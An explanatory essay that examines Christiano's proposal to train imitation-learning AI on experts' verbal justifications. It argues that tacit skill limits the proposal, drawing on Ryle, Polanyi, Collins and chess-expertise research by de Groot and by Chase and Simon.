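# Tacit expert skill as a limit on learning from verbal justifications

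## What does it mean to train an AI on justifications as well as actions?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as a demonstrator acted in the same situations. The demonstrator may be a surgeon, a translator or a Go player, and the training data usually record only what that person did. In one variant, the data also include a justification for each action, which is the expert's explanation of that choice, and the system learns to reproduce both. The justifications are meant to speed up learning and make the trained system easier to check. But experts can often do things they cannot explain, as philosophers have long observed. Tacit skill is the part of an expert's ability that shows in performance but that the expert cannot put into words, and it limits how much any set of recorded justifications can teach.

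Imitation learning produces a policy, which is a rule, written or learned, that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook section from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the usual contrast with reinforcement learning, where a system forms its policy from the results of its own actions. Imitation is more common than the name suggests. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though people don't usually call this imitation. Game-playing programs were mostly an exception, since they optimised for winning.

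Imitation is also appealing as a safety measure. In *Imitation-based agent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a system whose central loop outputs whatever behaviour best matches a reference human's, an idea he credited to Christiano. Such a system might avoid many of the undesirable things that an AI pursuing a goal could do but the human clearly would not.

### The Go example

Christiano argued for training on reasons as well as actions in a short essay, *Imitation and justification*, on Arbital, which was a website for explanatory writing. The essay is undated but probably appeared there in early 2016, because Christiano's companion piece on how common imitation is dates from 4 February 2016 and the index page of the series, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, was last edited two days earlier. The index lists a Medium blog as the original source, so the text may be somewhat older.

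Christiano's example is an AI that learns Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. In plain imitation, the AI observes human moves, learns to predict them, and plays by sampling from its predictions. In Christiano's version, the human also justifies each move, for instance by pointing out which groups of stones are dead (unable to escape capture, though still on the board). The AI trains on each move and its justification together. When it plays, it produces a move and a justification, then discards the justification.

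In the last step, only the move reaches the board. The justification is used in training and inspection. Christiano presents the procedure as one for arbitrary tasks, not just Go, and it doesn't need a separate training phase. Each time the AI would act, there is a small probability that it outputs its move and justification without acting on them. The human then supplies a move and justification for the same situation, and the comparison becomes new training data.

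### What the reasons are supposed to buy

The main claim is that an AI learns faster when it is trained on justifications as well as actions. A system that sees only moves has to work out the hidden structure behind them for itself. Christiano's example is the ladder breaker. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker keeps leaving the fleeing stones a single way out, so that they zigzag across the board until they hit the edge and die, or reach a friendly stone, the ladder breaker, that rescues them. Good players can see in advance how the chase would end, so they have little reason to play it out. A learner may therefore watch many games in which someone places a stone to break a ladder and no ladder ever appears. The moves alone don't show why the stone is there, so the learner would have to infer a chase that never happened. A remark of five or six words can explain it. Christiano adds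 that people learn this way too, and that a teacher's commentary is an essential part of how individual humans pick up new tasks. This is an argument from analogy, and later experiments would have to settle whether AI systems gain as much from commentary.

A second benefit is that errors become easier to diagnose. Suppose the AI plays badly because it treats a living group as dead. From the moves alone, developers would have to guess the cause. If the AI also outputs "this group is dead", they can see the false belief and know what to correct. This works only if the stated belief is the one that produced the move.

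The remaining benefit depends on how one defines imitation. Under one definition, an evaluator tries to distinguish human behaviour from the AI's, and the AI is trained to fool it, much as in generative adversarial networks, where one model produces samples and another tries to spot the fakes. Justifications give the evaluator more to go on. If it sees only a strange, complicated move, it cannot tell whether the move reflects a deep human idea or a machine's error, and because humans do sometimes play deep moves, it has to let many strange ones pass. When it also sees the human's reasons, it can make sense of more human moves, so it can safely give a low score to complex actions that do not serve "the kinds of goals the human would claim to pursue". However, the evaluator learns the goals that humans claim to have, and where these differ from the goals that actually guide them, it will train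 the AI to follow the claimed ones.

Christiano gave another reason for training on justifications in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* (apprenticeship learning is another name for learning from an expert's demonstrations). An evaluator that watches a whole game can easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one. Judging a single move is much harder, because its value is related in a complicated way to the value of the plan it belongs to, and the evaluator may not understand how. So if an AI is to take single steps, something has to connect each step to the plan. Christiano proposed "justified actions", which pair a single step with an explanation of why it is desirable.

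### Adding a critic

A human expert who has to defend a move against an objection will usually say more than one who only has to annotate it. Christiano's two-player variant uses something like this. One player, Alice, proposes an action and justifies it. The other, Bob, criticises the justification, and the two argue informally. In training, a human sometimes plays Alice and sometimes Bob, while an AI plays the other. Each AI tries to behave as a human would in its role, and nobody scores the argument. The evaluator reads the whole transcript and then guesses which players, if any, were machines.

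Winning the argument still matters indirectly. If a typical human observer would think the human in the game nearly always wins, the evaluator will learn to treat winning as evidence of being human, and the AI systems will have to argue well to pass as human. The idea comes from an earlier proposal by Christiano, in which a reviewer looks for the most doubtful part of an action or its justification and a human judges only that part. Bob has no role after training, when the operators get a move by stopping the exchange as soon as Alice proposes one.

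### Which comes first, the reason or the action?

Stopping there means that Alice proposes her action before she gives any reason for it. In the basic Go procedure Christiano left the order open, and he wrote no formula. Yet the order affects what a justification can do, and a little notation makes this plain. Suppose the system produces the reason first. Training then adjusts it to raise the following quantity, added up over all the expert's recorded decisions:

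log p(reason | situation) + log p(action | situation, reason)

Here p(reason | situation) is the probability that the system gives to the expert's actual words in that situation, and p(action | situation, reason) is the probability it gives to the expert's actual move once it has both the situation and the words. Raising the first term means getting better at predicting what the expert would say. Raising the second means getting better at predicting the move in the light of what the expert said. In play the system draws a reason, draws a move that fits it, and drops the reason, so its policy is an average over all the reasons it might have given, each weighted by its probability:

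p(action | situation) = Σ p(reason | situation) × p(action | situation, reason)

With the action first, the target becomes:

log p(action | situation) + log p(reason | situation, action)

By the chain rule of probability, both sums equal the log probability of the pair. In an invented example, an expert facing a certain position mentions a ladder 60% of the time and then plays move A in 90% of those cases. The rest of the time, the expert mentions territory and then plays A in 25% of cases. The pair "ladder, then A" therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In the other order, the expert plays A 64% of the time overall and cites the ladder in about 84% of those cases, and 0.64 × 0.84 is again about 0.54. A system that had learned the expert's joint behaviour perfectly would play A 64% of the time under either order.

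The order of reason and move matters because no real system learns perfectly. When the reason comes first, the system can use it to choose the move. This splits one hard prediction into two that may each be easier: noticing that a ladder is at stake, then finding a move given that it is. A false statement such as "this group is dead" can then cause a bad move, and correcting the statement can correct the play. But the statement need not affect the move. If the position alone already predicts the move well, the system can improve at the second prediction while making little use of the reason.

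When the action comes first, the system chooses its move before generating a justification. Justifications can then improve its moves only indirectly, through training. The same parameters predict both, so learning to explain ladders may make the system better at recognizing them. But because the justification comes after the move, finding a mistake in it gives weaker grounds for thinking that the mistake led to the move. This order can save computation, since the system can stop after the move without generating a justification.

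A move in Go is one choice among at most a few hundred points, while a justification may run to dozens of words, and its log probability adds up a term for every word. Unless the developers reweight the move and the justification, much of the training can go into matching the expert's phrasing, whichever comes first.

### The difficulties Christiano admits

Christiano writes in his Arbital essay that the justifications "might have to be adjusted in order to be learnable", but he does not say how. His Arbital piece on apprenticeship learning contains a partial answer, which is that explanations need not be in natural language. A Go expert could label groups as alive or dead, or mark the features that bear on the current move, and the AI could learn to predict these labels along with the moves. This would let experts record some judgements they cannot explain, since a player may be able to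 tell at a glance that a group is dead without being able to say how. The labels would still cover only what the expert can pick out and report. In the same piece, Christiano expected that a project of this sort might spend thousands of dollars, or hundreds of hours of researchers' or volunteers' time, on collecting data.

He sees the main difficulty as being that imitating a human may be harder than solving the problem. A program can play Go well in many ways, but there is only one way to play exactly like a given master. Eli, a commenter on an online forum, makes the point in notes that beating the historical master Shusaku is easier for a program than playing games a scholar could not tell from his.

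When an AI cannot imitate a person exactly, its closest imitation may perform the task badly. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks just like the human's failure. The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by several natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time, because the data contain failures like its own and no slow successes.

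His remedy is for the human to do the task in a way that is easy for the AI to imitate. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets this up as a game between Hugh, the human, Arthur, the AI, and Eva, an evaluator that tries to tell them apart. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, though Hugh must always complete the task. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* shows why this helps with the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The AI may then keep trying for stars it cannot get and end with very few points, even though it could have matched the human's score by other means. If the human sees what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another rule. This requires Hugh to understand Eva's model, through detailed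 feedback, a transparent model or Eva's explanations of her verdicts.

The AI can learn only what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities this way, and he warns that it may be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. More exactly, the scheme fails when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two sets, one containing no method that works for Hugh and the other containing none that works for Arthur.

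He did not apply the game to justifications in particular, but it is easy to see how it applies, and this is awkward for the proposal. An expert who wants to be easy to imitate could make only moves that he can fully explain. His reasons would then explain his play much better, but he would very likely play worse, because he would not be using the skills he cannot put into words. If he plays at full strength instead, he will have little explanation for some of his moves. Asked why he put a stone on one point and not on its neighbour, he may say only that it makes good shape, the Go term for an efficient arrangement of stones.

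An AI can learn to repeat the phrase "good shape" almost at once, but it cannot learn from the phrase which arrangements are efficient. It must learn that from the moves, as it would have without any justification. When it misjudges a shape, the phrase does not help anyone locate the mistake. The evaluator has also heard humans say "good shape" about excellent moves, and so has no grounds for rejecting a poor move that comes with the same words. All three of the benefits that Christiano claims therefore depend on how much of the expert's skill the reasons contain, which his proposal does not measure.

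## Why might experts be unable to say what guides them?

A Go player who explains a move by saying that it makes good shape is not necessarily holding anything back. He may have no fuller answer to give. Philosophers have tried since the 1940s to explain why, and their arguments, put together and applied to training data, come to something like this:

1. People can act skilfully without first consulting a rule.
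2. While they act, they rely on many clues that they are not attending to, and they can usually report only what they attend to.
3. Practice widens the gap, because steps that a learner once recited become automatic.
4. So an expert who justifies an action leaves out part of what guided it.
5. Justification data contain only what experts say, so they leave out the same part.

Every explanation in this list could be true even if the missing part can be put into words. Readers often conclude from the same arguments that it can't be, but that stronger claim needs separate support.

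### Ryle's regress

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) argues against the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then carrying it out. Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he may fail to think of the right maxim when he needs it, or think of it and not see how it applies to the position.

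Another rule about when to use the maxims would not help him, because he would have to apply that rule well too. If every intelligent act had to begin with an intelligent act of considering a rule, nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with assembly instructions. Anyone who follows them must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver, and if that knowledge took the form of further instructions, following those would require still more instructions, without end.

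The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs Ryle's regress argument from three assumptions. The first is that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition, meaning a statement that is true or false. The second is that doing something involves using one's knowledge of how to do it. The third is that using knowledge of a proposition involves contemplating that proposition. But contemplating is also something one does, so it requires contemplating a further proposition about how to contemplate, and so on without end. Ryle rejected the first assumption, while his critics reject the others. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that a person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, usually without putting it into words even silently.

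Ginet's objection weakens Ryle's conclusion about the nature of know-how, but it supports the argument about experts, because Ginet also holds that people use knowledge without putting it into words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle was attacking the idea that people consult recipes or other instructions to act. The two sides hardly differ on that point, so the first premise seems safe from this objection.

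Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to say why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he named Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking as writers who had extracted the principles of a practice. But extracting principles is a different skill from the practice itself. Ryle said that to give good advice, a person must at least be able to abstract, to express and to impress. A person can have either these abilities or skill at the practice without the other, so a strong Go player may be a poor annotator of his own games.

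### The reply that skill is knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in 2001. They argued that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way one could swim. Much of their argument is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and she knows where to find one only if she knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?"

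Intellectualists, who hold that skill is knowledge of facts, generally deny that people can state everything they know, so on their view experts may still be unable to state the facts that guide them. They have to take this position because of an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the fact but still can't swim. Intellectualists often reply that he can recognize the way of swimming by sight but does not represent it in the practical form that would let him carry it out. Carlotta Pavese compares this practical form to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can already perform. Critics find the notion obscure, and some suspect that it is know-how under another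 name.

Stanley answers the objection that facts must be statable with the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can explain his method only by acting it out and saying, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has expressed something he knows, but a transcript would leave out the demonstration, so a developer who collects written reasons would gain nothing from it. Stanley also proposed that automatic mechanisms stop Ryle's regress. *Problems with Intellectualism*, a reply to his book, argues that this cannot yield an adequate account of skilful action. Whichever view is right, an automatic mechanism is no easier for an expert to describe than an ability, so intellectualists could be correct about what know-how is without making it easier to write down.

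### Attending from clues to a whole

Ryle showed that people need not consult rules, but he said less about what guides them instead. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave a fuller account. He coined the slogan that we can know more than we can tell, and in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) he explained it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone feeling his way with a stick at first feels it jerk against his hand. Once he has learned to use it, he feels the tip knocking against objects. He still depends on the jerks, but he attends to the objects. Polanyi called his awareness of the objects focal and his awareness of the jerks subsidiary. He found the same structure in swimming, recognising a face and diagnosing a disease. In each case, people attend *from* many clues *to* the whole that the clues make up.

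Experts can say what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of the clues they merely rely on. Switching their attention to the clues doesn't by itself produce a better report, because they can then no longer use the clues to perform the task. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. This is a problem for anyone who collects justifications, because an expert who has to explain himself while he performs may perform worse, and one who explains himself afterwards has to reconstruct clues that he never attended to.

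People can recognise a face by many details they cannot name. The British police of Polanyi's day had a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

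Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. A rider who starts to tip must turn towards the side he is tipping to, and Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for how sharply: the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. For small angles, elementary physics supplies the constant:

r ≈ v² / (g × α)

Here r is the radius of the curve, v the speed, α the tilt in radians and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 0.1 radian (about six degrees), the radius should be about 25 metres. At twice the speed and the same tilt, it should be about 100 metres. No one learns to ride by working this out. The formula also omits how riders start a turn. They briefly steer the other way, and most don't know they do it.

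Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not correctly identify the syllables when questioned. Other psychologists disputed the result in the 1950s, and the wider literature on unconscious influences has remained in dispute. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions is weak because the experimenters tested awareness badly. In their view, experimenters should ask about the information that actually bears on the choice, ask at the time of the choice, and use a test sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge, such as when someone cannot name a syllable but noticed its first letter.

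This criticism matters less to Polanyi's account than it may seem, because he denied that subsidiary awareness is unconscious. He pointed out that a skier at full speed is acutely conscious of steering his whole body but cannot explain how he stays upright. An expert's justifications can be incomplete simply because some clues were at the edge of his attention when he acted and hard to put into words later. But if Newell and Shanks are right, specific questions asked soon after he acts could recover more of those clues than his casual remarks would, and some of the omissions are due to how people ask.

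### What practice does to stated steps

Some of what experts leave unsaid began as words. Polanyi describes someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. When he first drives, he has to match the text to the objects in front of him and carry out each operation as the manual prescribes. As he practises, the text moves to the back of his mind and skill replaces it almost entirely.

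With practice, a skill can become automatic, a process psychologists call automatisation. Learner drivers at first hold an instruction in mind as they act on it, so they can report it. After enough repetition, the situation prompts the action directly, and they no longer need to recall the instruction. They may still be able to recite the manual, but by then their driving may depend on much that isn't in it.

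The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, built a theory of expertise on the shift from following rules to acting intuitively. Their 1980 report for the US Air Force's research office, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Teaching slides from the University of Michigan describe each stage. Novices apply general rules to features they can identify without understanding the context. Competent performers notice recurring patterns, and proficient ones use memorised maxims to help them judge which aspects of the situation matter. Experts find the appropriate action intuitively, and masters do so with minimal mental effort.

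In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) defend the Dreyfus brothers' claim that experts, when things are going normally, neither solve problems nor make decisions but "do what normally works". If so, an expert asked for the reasons behind a routine action may have no reasoning to report. Because the claim covers only normal conditions, experts may still deliberate over unusual cases, and the reasons they give there may be more informative.

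The brothers based their model on descriptions of how people acquire skills, so it is better evidence of what expertise feels like than of what causes an expert's actions. Clinical evidence bears more directly on whether people can have a skill without being able to state what they know. After brain surgery for epilepsy, the patient HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. He could not have reported what he was learning, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. Intellectualists point out that HM could not begin the task on any trial until someone told him again what to do, so part of the skill still depended on words. The case suggests that instructions can get someone started on a task without containing what later improves their performance.

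Automatic skill can still involve judgment. Ryle distinguished drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces a person who can judge and correct his own performance. A practised driver, for example, brakes differently on ice even if he cannot list what he does.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a skill cannot be put into words may mean any of these:

- Nobody could state it, even in principle.
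- Somebody could state it, but at a length that nobody could write or use.
- Experts do not state it when someone asks them.

The British sociologist Harry Collins, known for studying how scientists learned to build a laser, complained that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted by Kiesling in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). According to Chicago Reference's summary, Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides it into three types. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society.

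Experts may not state relational knowledge when asked, even though it can be stated. According to Commoncog, a blog on expertise, Collins's reasons include not knowing how to state it and not wanting to, as when a craftsman guards a trade secret. Scientists can describe somatic knowledge, but the performer cannot, and could not use the scientists' description anyway. Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. Collective knowledge is his best candidate for something nobody can state, because usage keeps changing and people pick it up by living among those who share it.

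Good arguments that an individual's skill is unstatable in principle are harder to find. Ryle denied this claim. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but saw no contradiction, because his claim was about people who could perform those acts before anyone had identified them. He added that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover the knack of coordinating them. He also held that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because a reader has to understand a statement before he can use it. That may well be true, but it applies to every statement, including both "this group is dead" and "this makes good shape", so it cannot explain why one of them teaches a learner more than the other.

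### Does it matter that the variables are continuous?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) claims that skill is tacit because the variables behind it are continuous and coupled, not because it involves many rules. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut depends on many variables, including the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force he applies, the individual ox and the wear on the blade. The best value of each depends on the others. Cheng concludes that discrete rules cannot capture such a skill even in principle, and he cites the failure of expert systems, which engineers in the 1980s programmed with rules they had gathered by interviewing experts.

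Skills are harder to describe when their variables are coupled, meaning that the right setting for one depends on the others. Suppose that only the seven variables Cheng names mattered, and that each had ten settings. If they were independent, a manual could treat them one at a time, in seventy entries. If the right choice depended on the whole combination, a full table would need ten million. But coupling of this kind only makes the description longer, and Cheng rejects length as the explanation. He grants that in theory a thick enough manual could describe any phenomenon, but says that this is impossible in practice. This does not fit his later claim that the task is impossible in principle.

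Continuous variables that depend on one another don't always require a long description. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle relates three such variables in one line. What matters is whether a short description exists. A skill can also be hard to describe when it involves no continuous variables. A Go board has a finite number of points, each black, white or empty, yet strong players still struggle to say what makes a good shape.

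The history of expert systems also leaves open whether expert skill can be fully stated. Cheng, who offers no experiment, reasons that any complete set of readable rules would amount to an expert system, and that language models outperform expert systems. This shows at most that the rules people managed to write were inadequate, since there could be better rules that nobody wrote. The engineers who built expert systems relied on what experts told them, so their failure fits the more modest claim that experts left things out. A language model's parameters are a finite list of numbers that a digital computer stores in full. They describe the model's behaviour exactly, but no human can read them as an explanation. Cheng's argument therefore gives good reason to think that some skills would take too long to state, but little reason to think that they are impossible to state.

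### Silence is enough

The weakest of the three claims is the one that matters for justification data, because an AI learns only from the reasons that experts record. A baker might judge whether a loaf is done by its colour and smell but write only about the colour. If two loaves are equally brown but only one smells done, he takes that one out and leaves the other in, and his notes for both say "golden brown". The notes are true but do not explain why he treated the loaves differently. A chemist might be able to describe the smell in full, but the AI cannot learn from a description that is not in the data.

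An unmentioned clue does no harm if it always agrees with a mentioned one. If the bread smelled right exactly when it was golden brown, the baker's notes could omit the smell, even though it guided him, without making the learner less accurate. So the premises show that justifications are incomplete, but not that the omissions matter much. The loss depends on how often the unspoken clues change the decision.

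The stronger claims matter when someone tries to repair the notes. If the baker simply took the smell for granted, a second question may get him to mention it. If he relies on it but cannot describe it, more questions may only get him to say more about colour. A developer could then put a sensor in the oven and record the vapour with each decision. That would give the AI the missing clue, but as part of the situation, not as one of the baker's reasons.

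## How much of their skill can chess and Go players put into words?

Chess is convenient for studying how much of a skill people can put into words, because players can talk while they choose a move and an analyst can then check how good the move was. Psychologists have studied Go players much less, so most conclusions about Go depend on its similarity to chess.

Much of the research goes back to *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), first published in Dutch in 1946. Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong player, showed people an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament and to say every thought aloud, including ideas that proved wrong. This gave him think-aloud reports, which are records of what people say while doing a task, without being asked for reasons. His subjects ranged from club players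 to six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote down their words as they spoke.

A think-aloud report should contain more of a player's thinking than a justification does, because the player also mentions moves he rejects and questions he can't answer. Anything missing from the think-aloud report will probably also be missing from a short comment on the chosen move.

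### What the reports had in common

Many people supposed that masters win because they calculate further ahead. De Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, who rank just below masters, on the same position. The averages were close:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Length of the longest line, counting each side's moves separately | 6.8 | 6.6 |
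| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |

The moves they chose differed much more in quality. On de Groot's scale, four of the grandmasters scored 9 and the fifth scored 7, while no expert scored more than 6. He concluded that one cannot generally tell a grandmaster's report from an expert's by its form. The grandmasters talked about better moves without talking or calculating much more. Ten players and one position are too few to rule out a modest difference in depth, and average depth does rise with skill in later data. Still, a difference of 0.2 moves could hardly explain so large a gap in quality.

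De Groot gave four reasons why the players' spoken reports had gaps. Players are unaware of some steps in their thinking, and other steps pass too quickly to say aloud. Some thoughts have no words ready, and a player who stopped to find them would lose his train of thought. Finally, players sometimes suppress a step, for example when they notice a mistake before saying it aloud. The grandmaster Savielly Tartakower, a well-known chess journalist, spent the first part of one session making polished remarks about the position while avoiding any judgement of it. A developer who trains an AI on published commentary should expect some remarks of this kind.

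### What masters see in a few seconds

De Groot thought that masters find better moves because experience lets them see at once what a position is about. To test this, he showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Over 14 positions, Euwe earned 93% of the possible points, as did de Groot himself, who represented the masters. An expert earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%. The test had only one player per class, and de Groot had an interest in the result.

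In *Perception in Chess*, the psychologists Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After seeing a position of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds, the master replaced about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on positions from real games. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Later studies with more players found that skilled players keep a small advantage on random positions, but it is much smaller than their advantage on real ones.

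Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A person can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, that is enough for most of a board. Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing each piece as the player placed it. Pieces from the same chunk tended to go down less than two seconds apart, and longer pauses marked a new chunk. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the tasks and found the same two-second boundary, but its masters used substantially larger chunks than Chase and Simon's master had in 1973.

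Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a master stores roughly 50,000 chunks. They inferred the figure from how many patterns a player would need to recall real positions as well as masters do, assuming that short-term memory holds only about half a dozen chunks. The psychologist Dennis Holding disputed the estimate, but a later computer simulation supported it.

### How a pattern can suggest a move without a reason

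On this theory, recognising a pattern of pieces also reminds a master of a move that tends to be good there, which he can then examine. He may have learned the link between pattern and move years earlier, by reasoning, by losing a game or by copying a stronger player, but he doesn't have to recall how he learned it for the move to come to mind. De Groot similarly describes intuition as experience that a player uses without remembering where or how he acquired it. According to Chase and Simon, practice in chess replaces conscious steps with fast perception, which players probably cannot observe in themselves.

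A master would struggle to list the patterns he knows, because a pattern comes to mind when he sees it on a board, not when someone asks for a list. At 15 words each, 50,000 patterns would take 750,000 words, which is long but not impossible. Even with the list, a learner would not know which move to prefer when a real position contains several patterns, which may suggest different moves.

The patterns are also more specific than the words players have for them. Masters recall a mirrored position less well than the original, even though mirroring preserves every attack, defence and pin. If they remembered only the features a commentator would name, mirroring should make little difference.

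These experiments measure memory for positions, and good recall does not prove that players find moves by recognizing patterns. De Groot's sessions offer a little direct evidence that they can. In one, Euwe looked at a crowded position for five seconds, reproduced all 22 pieces and mentioned a single move, which was the only winning one. He explained that it removed White's most dangerous knight. So players may still be able to explain a move they found by recognition, at least when it answers a threat they have a name for.

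### Fast play and slow thought

If much of the skill is recognition, strong players should remain strong when they have almost no time to calculate. Bruce Burns tested this in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), using three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each player has about five minutes per game. Although this is less than 5% of the usual time, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

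People who practise a lot may get better at both recognising and calculating, so blitz results could predict ratings even if slow games depended mostly on calculation. The 81% figure therefore doesn't show that 81% of chess skill is recognition. Blitz also leaves some time to calculate, since five minutes for 40 moves is seven or eight seconds per move, which is enough to check a short line. In the same data, the gap between stronger and weaker players was narrower in blitz, as we would expect if calculation normally helps the stronger players.

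Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches provide a second line of evidence. He played four to eight members of a national team at once, so he had little time for each board. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, which Simon wrote in 1996 with the psychologist Fernand Gobet, reports that Kasparov's results in these matches implied a rating only slightly below his tournament rating.

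Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) studied errors instead of results. They used a chess program to find mistakes in grandmasters' games, and found that the same players made more mistakes, and worse ones, in rapid games than in slow ones. They concluded that search, meaning the calculation of possible moves and replies, matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet (2003) replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the new data supported his own theory, which combines recognition with search. In this theory, players use patterns they recognise to pick out the few lines worth calculating. A hurried player should then make more mistakes too, so counting errors cannot decide between the two sides. Counting the errors a program finds probably also favours search, because the mistakes it finds most easily are those that a few moves of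 calculation would have prevented.

*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested whether strong players depend on fast processes more than weak players do. Differences in skill predicted results less well as the games got faster, which suggests that strong players need slow thought at least as much as weak ones. This is hard to reconcile with Burns's finding that blitz reduces the effect of skill differences less among stronger players.

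*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the first move that players mentioned in tactical problems with the move they chose after thinking. Both stronger and weaker players chose better moves after thinking. Tactical problems have a best move that calculation can find, so they are where thought should help most. The result therefore doesn't justify the broader claim in eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) that people are better off thinking than relying on intuition. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports an experiment in which players gave a fast choice, further candidates and a final choice in both tactical and long-term strategic positions. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time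 pressure.

The studies agree that players use both recognition and search, but disagree about how much each contributes. Resolving that disagreement would not show how much players can put into words, because both fast and slow thinking include parts they can explain and parts they can't. Euwe recognised his move within five seconds and could explain it. A player who calculates for ten minutes still has to stop each line somewhere and judge the resulting position, and he may be unable to explain that judgement.

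### One position in detail

De Groot gave 19 players, including the ten in the comparison above, one position from a game he had played in 1936. In modern notation, where a letter gives the column and a number the row, White has bishops on a2 and g5 and knights on c3 and e5. Black has knights on d5 and f6 and bishops on c6 and e7. White's best move is to take the d5 knight with the a2 bishop.

Black can recapture in three ways. If he uses his other knight, White wins a piece. If he uses his bishop, White exchanges some pieces and then plays a knight to d7, where it attacks the queen and a rook. So Black must recapture with a pawn. White then brings his queen to f3, pressuring the knight on f6, which can hardly move. De Groot's later analysis shows that White wins by force from there, though one of the lines is nine moves long.

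The Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres found the capture in six minutes. He considered three first moves, although White has more than fifty legal ones. His report contains:

- a threat against him, since Black attacks the pawn on b2;
- the reasons why Black cannot recapture with the knight or the bishop;
- a short line after the pawn recapture, ending in a position that "will probably win";
- the verdict that White will win.

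He mentions no long-term plan, and he leaves several things unexplained:

- how White would meet the threat to the pawn;
- what made him think of the capture;
- why nearly all the other legal moves never came up;
- how he knew that the final position was good enough.

Asking Keres a further question would probably have filled the first of these gaps, because the answer is a line of moves he could have worked out on the spot.

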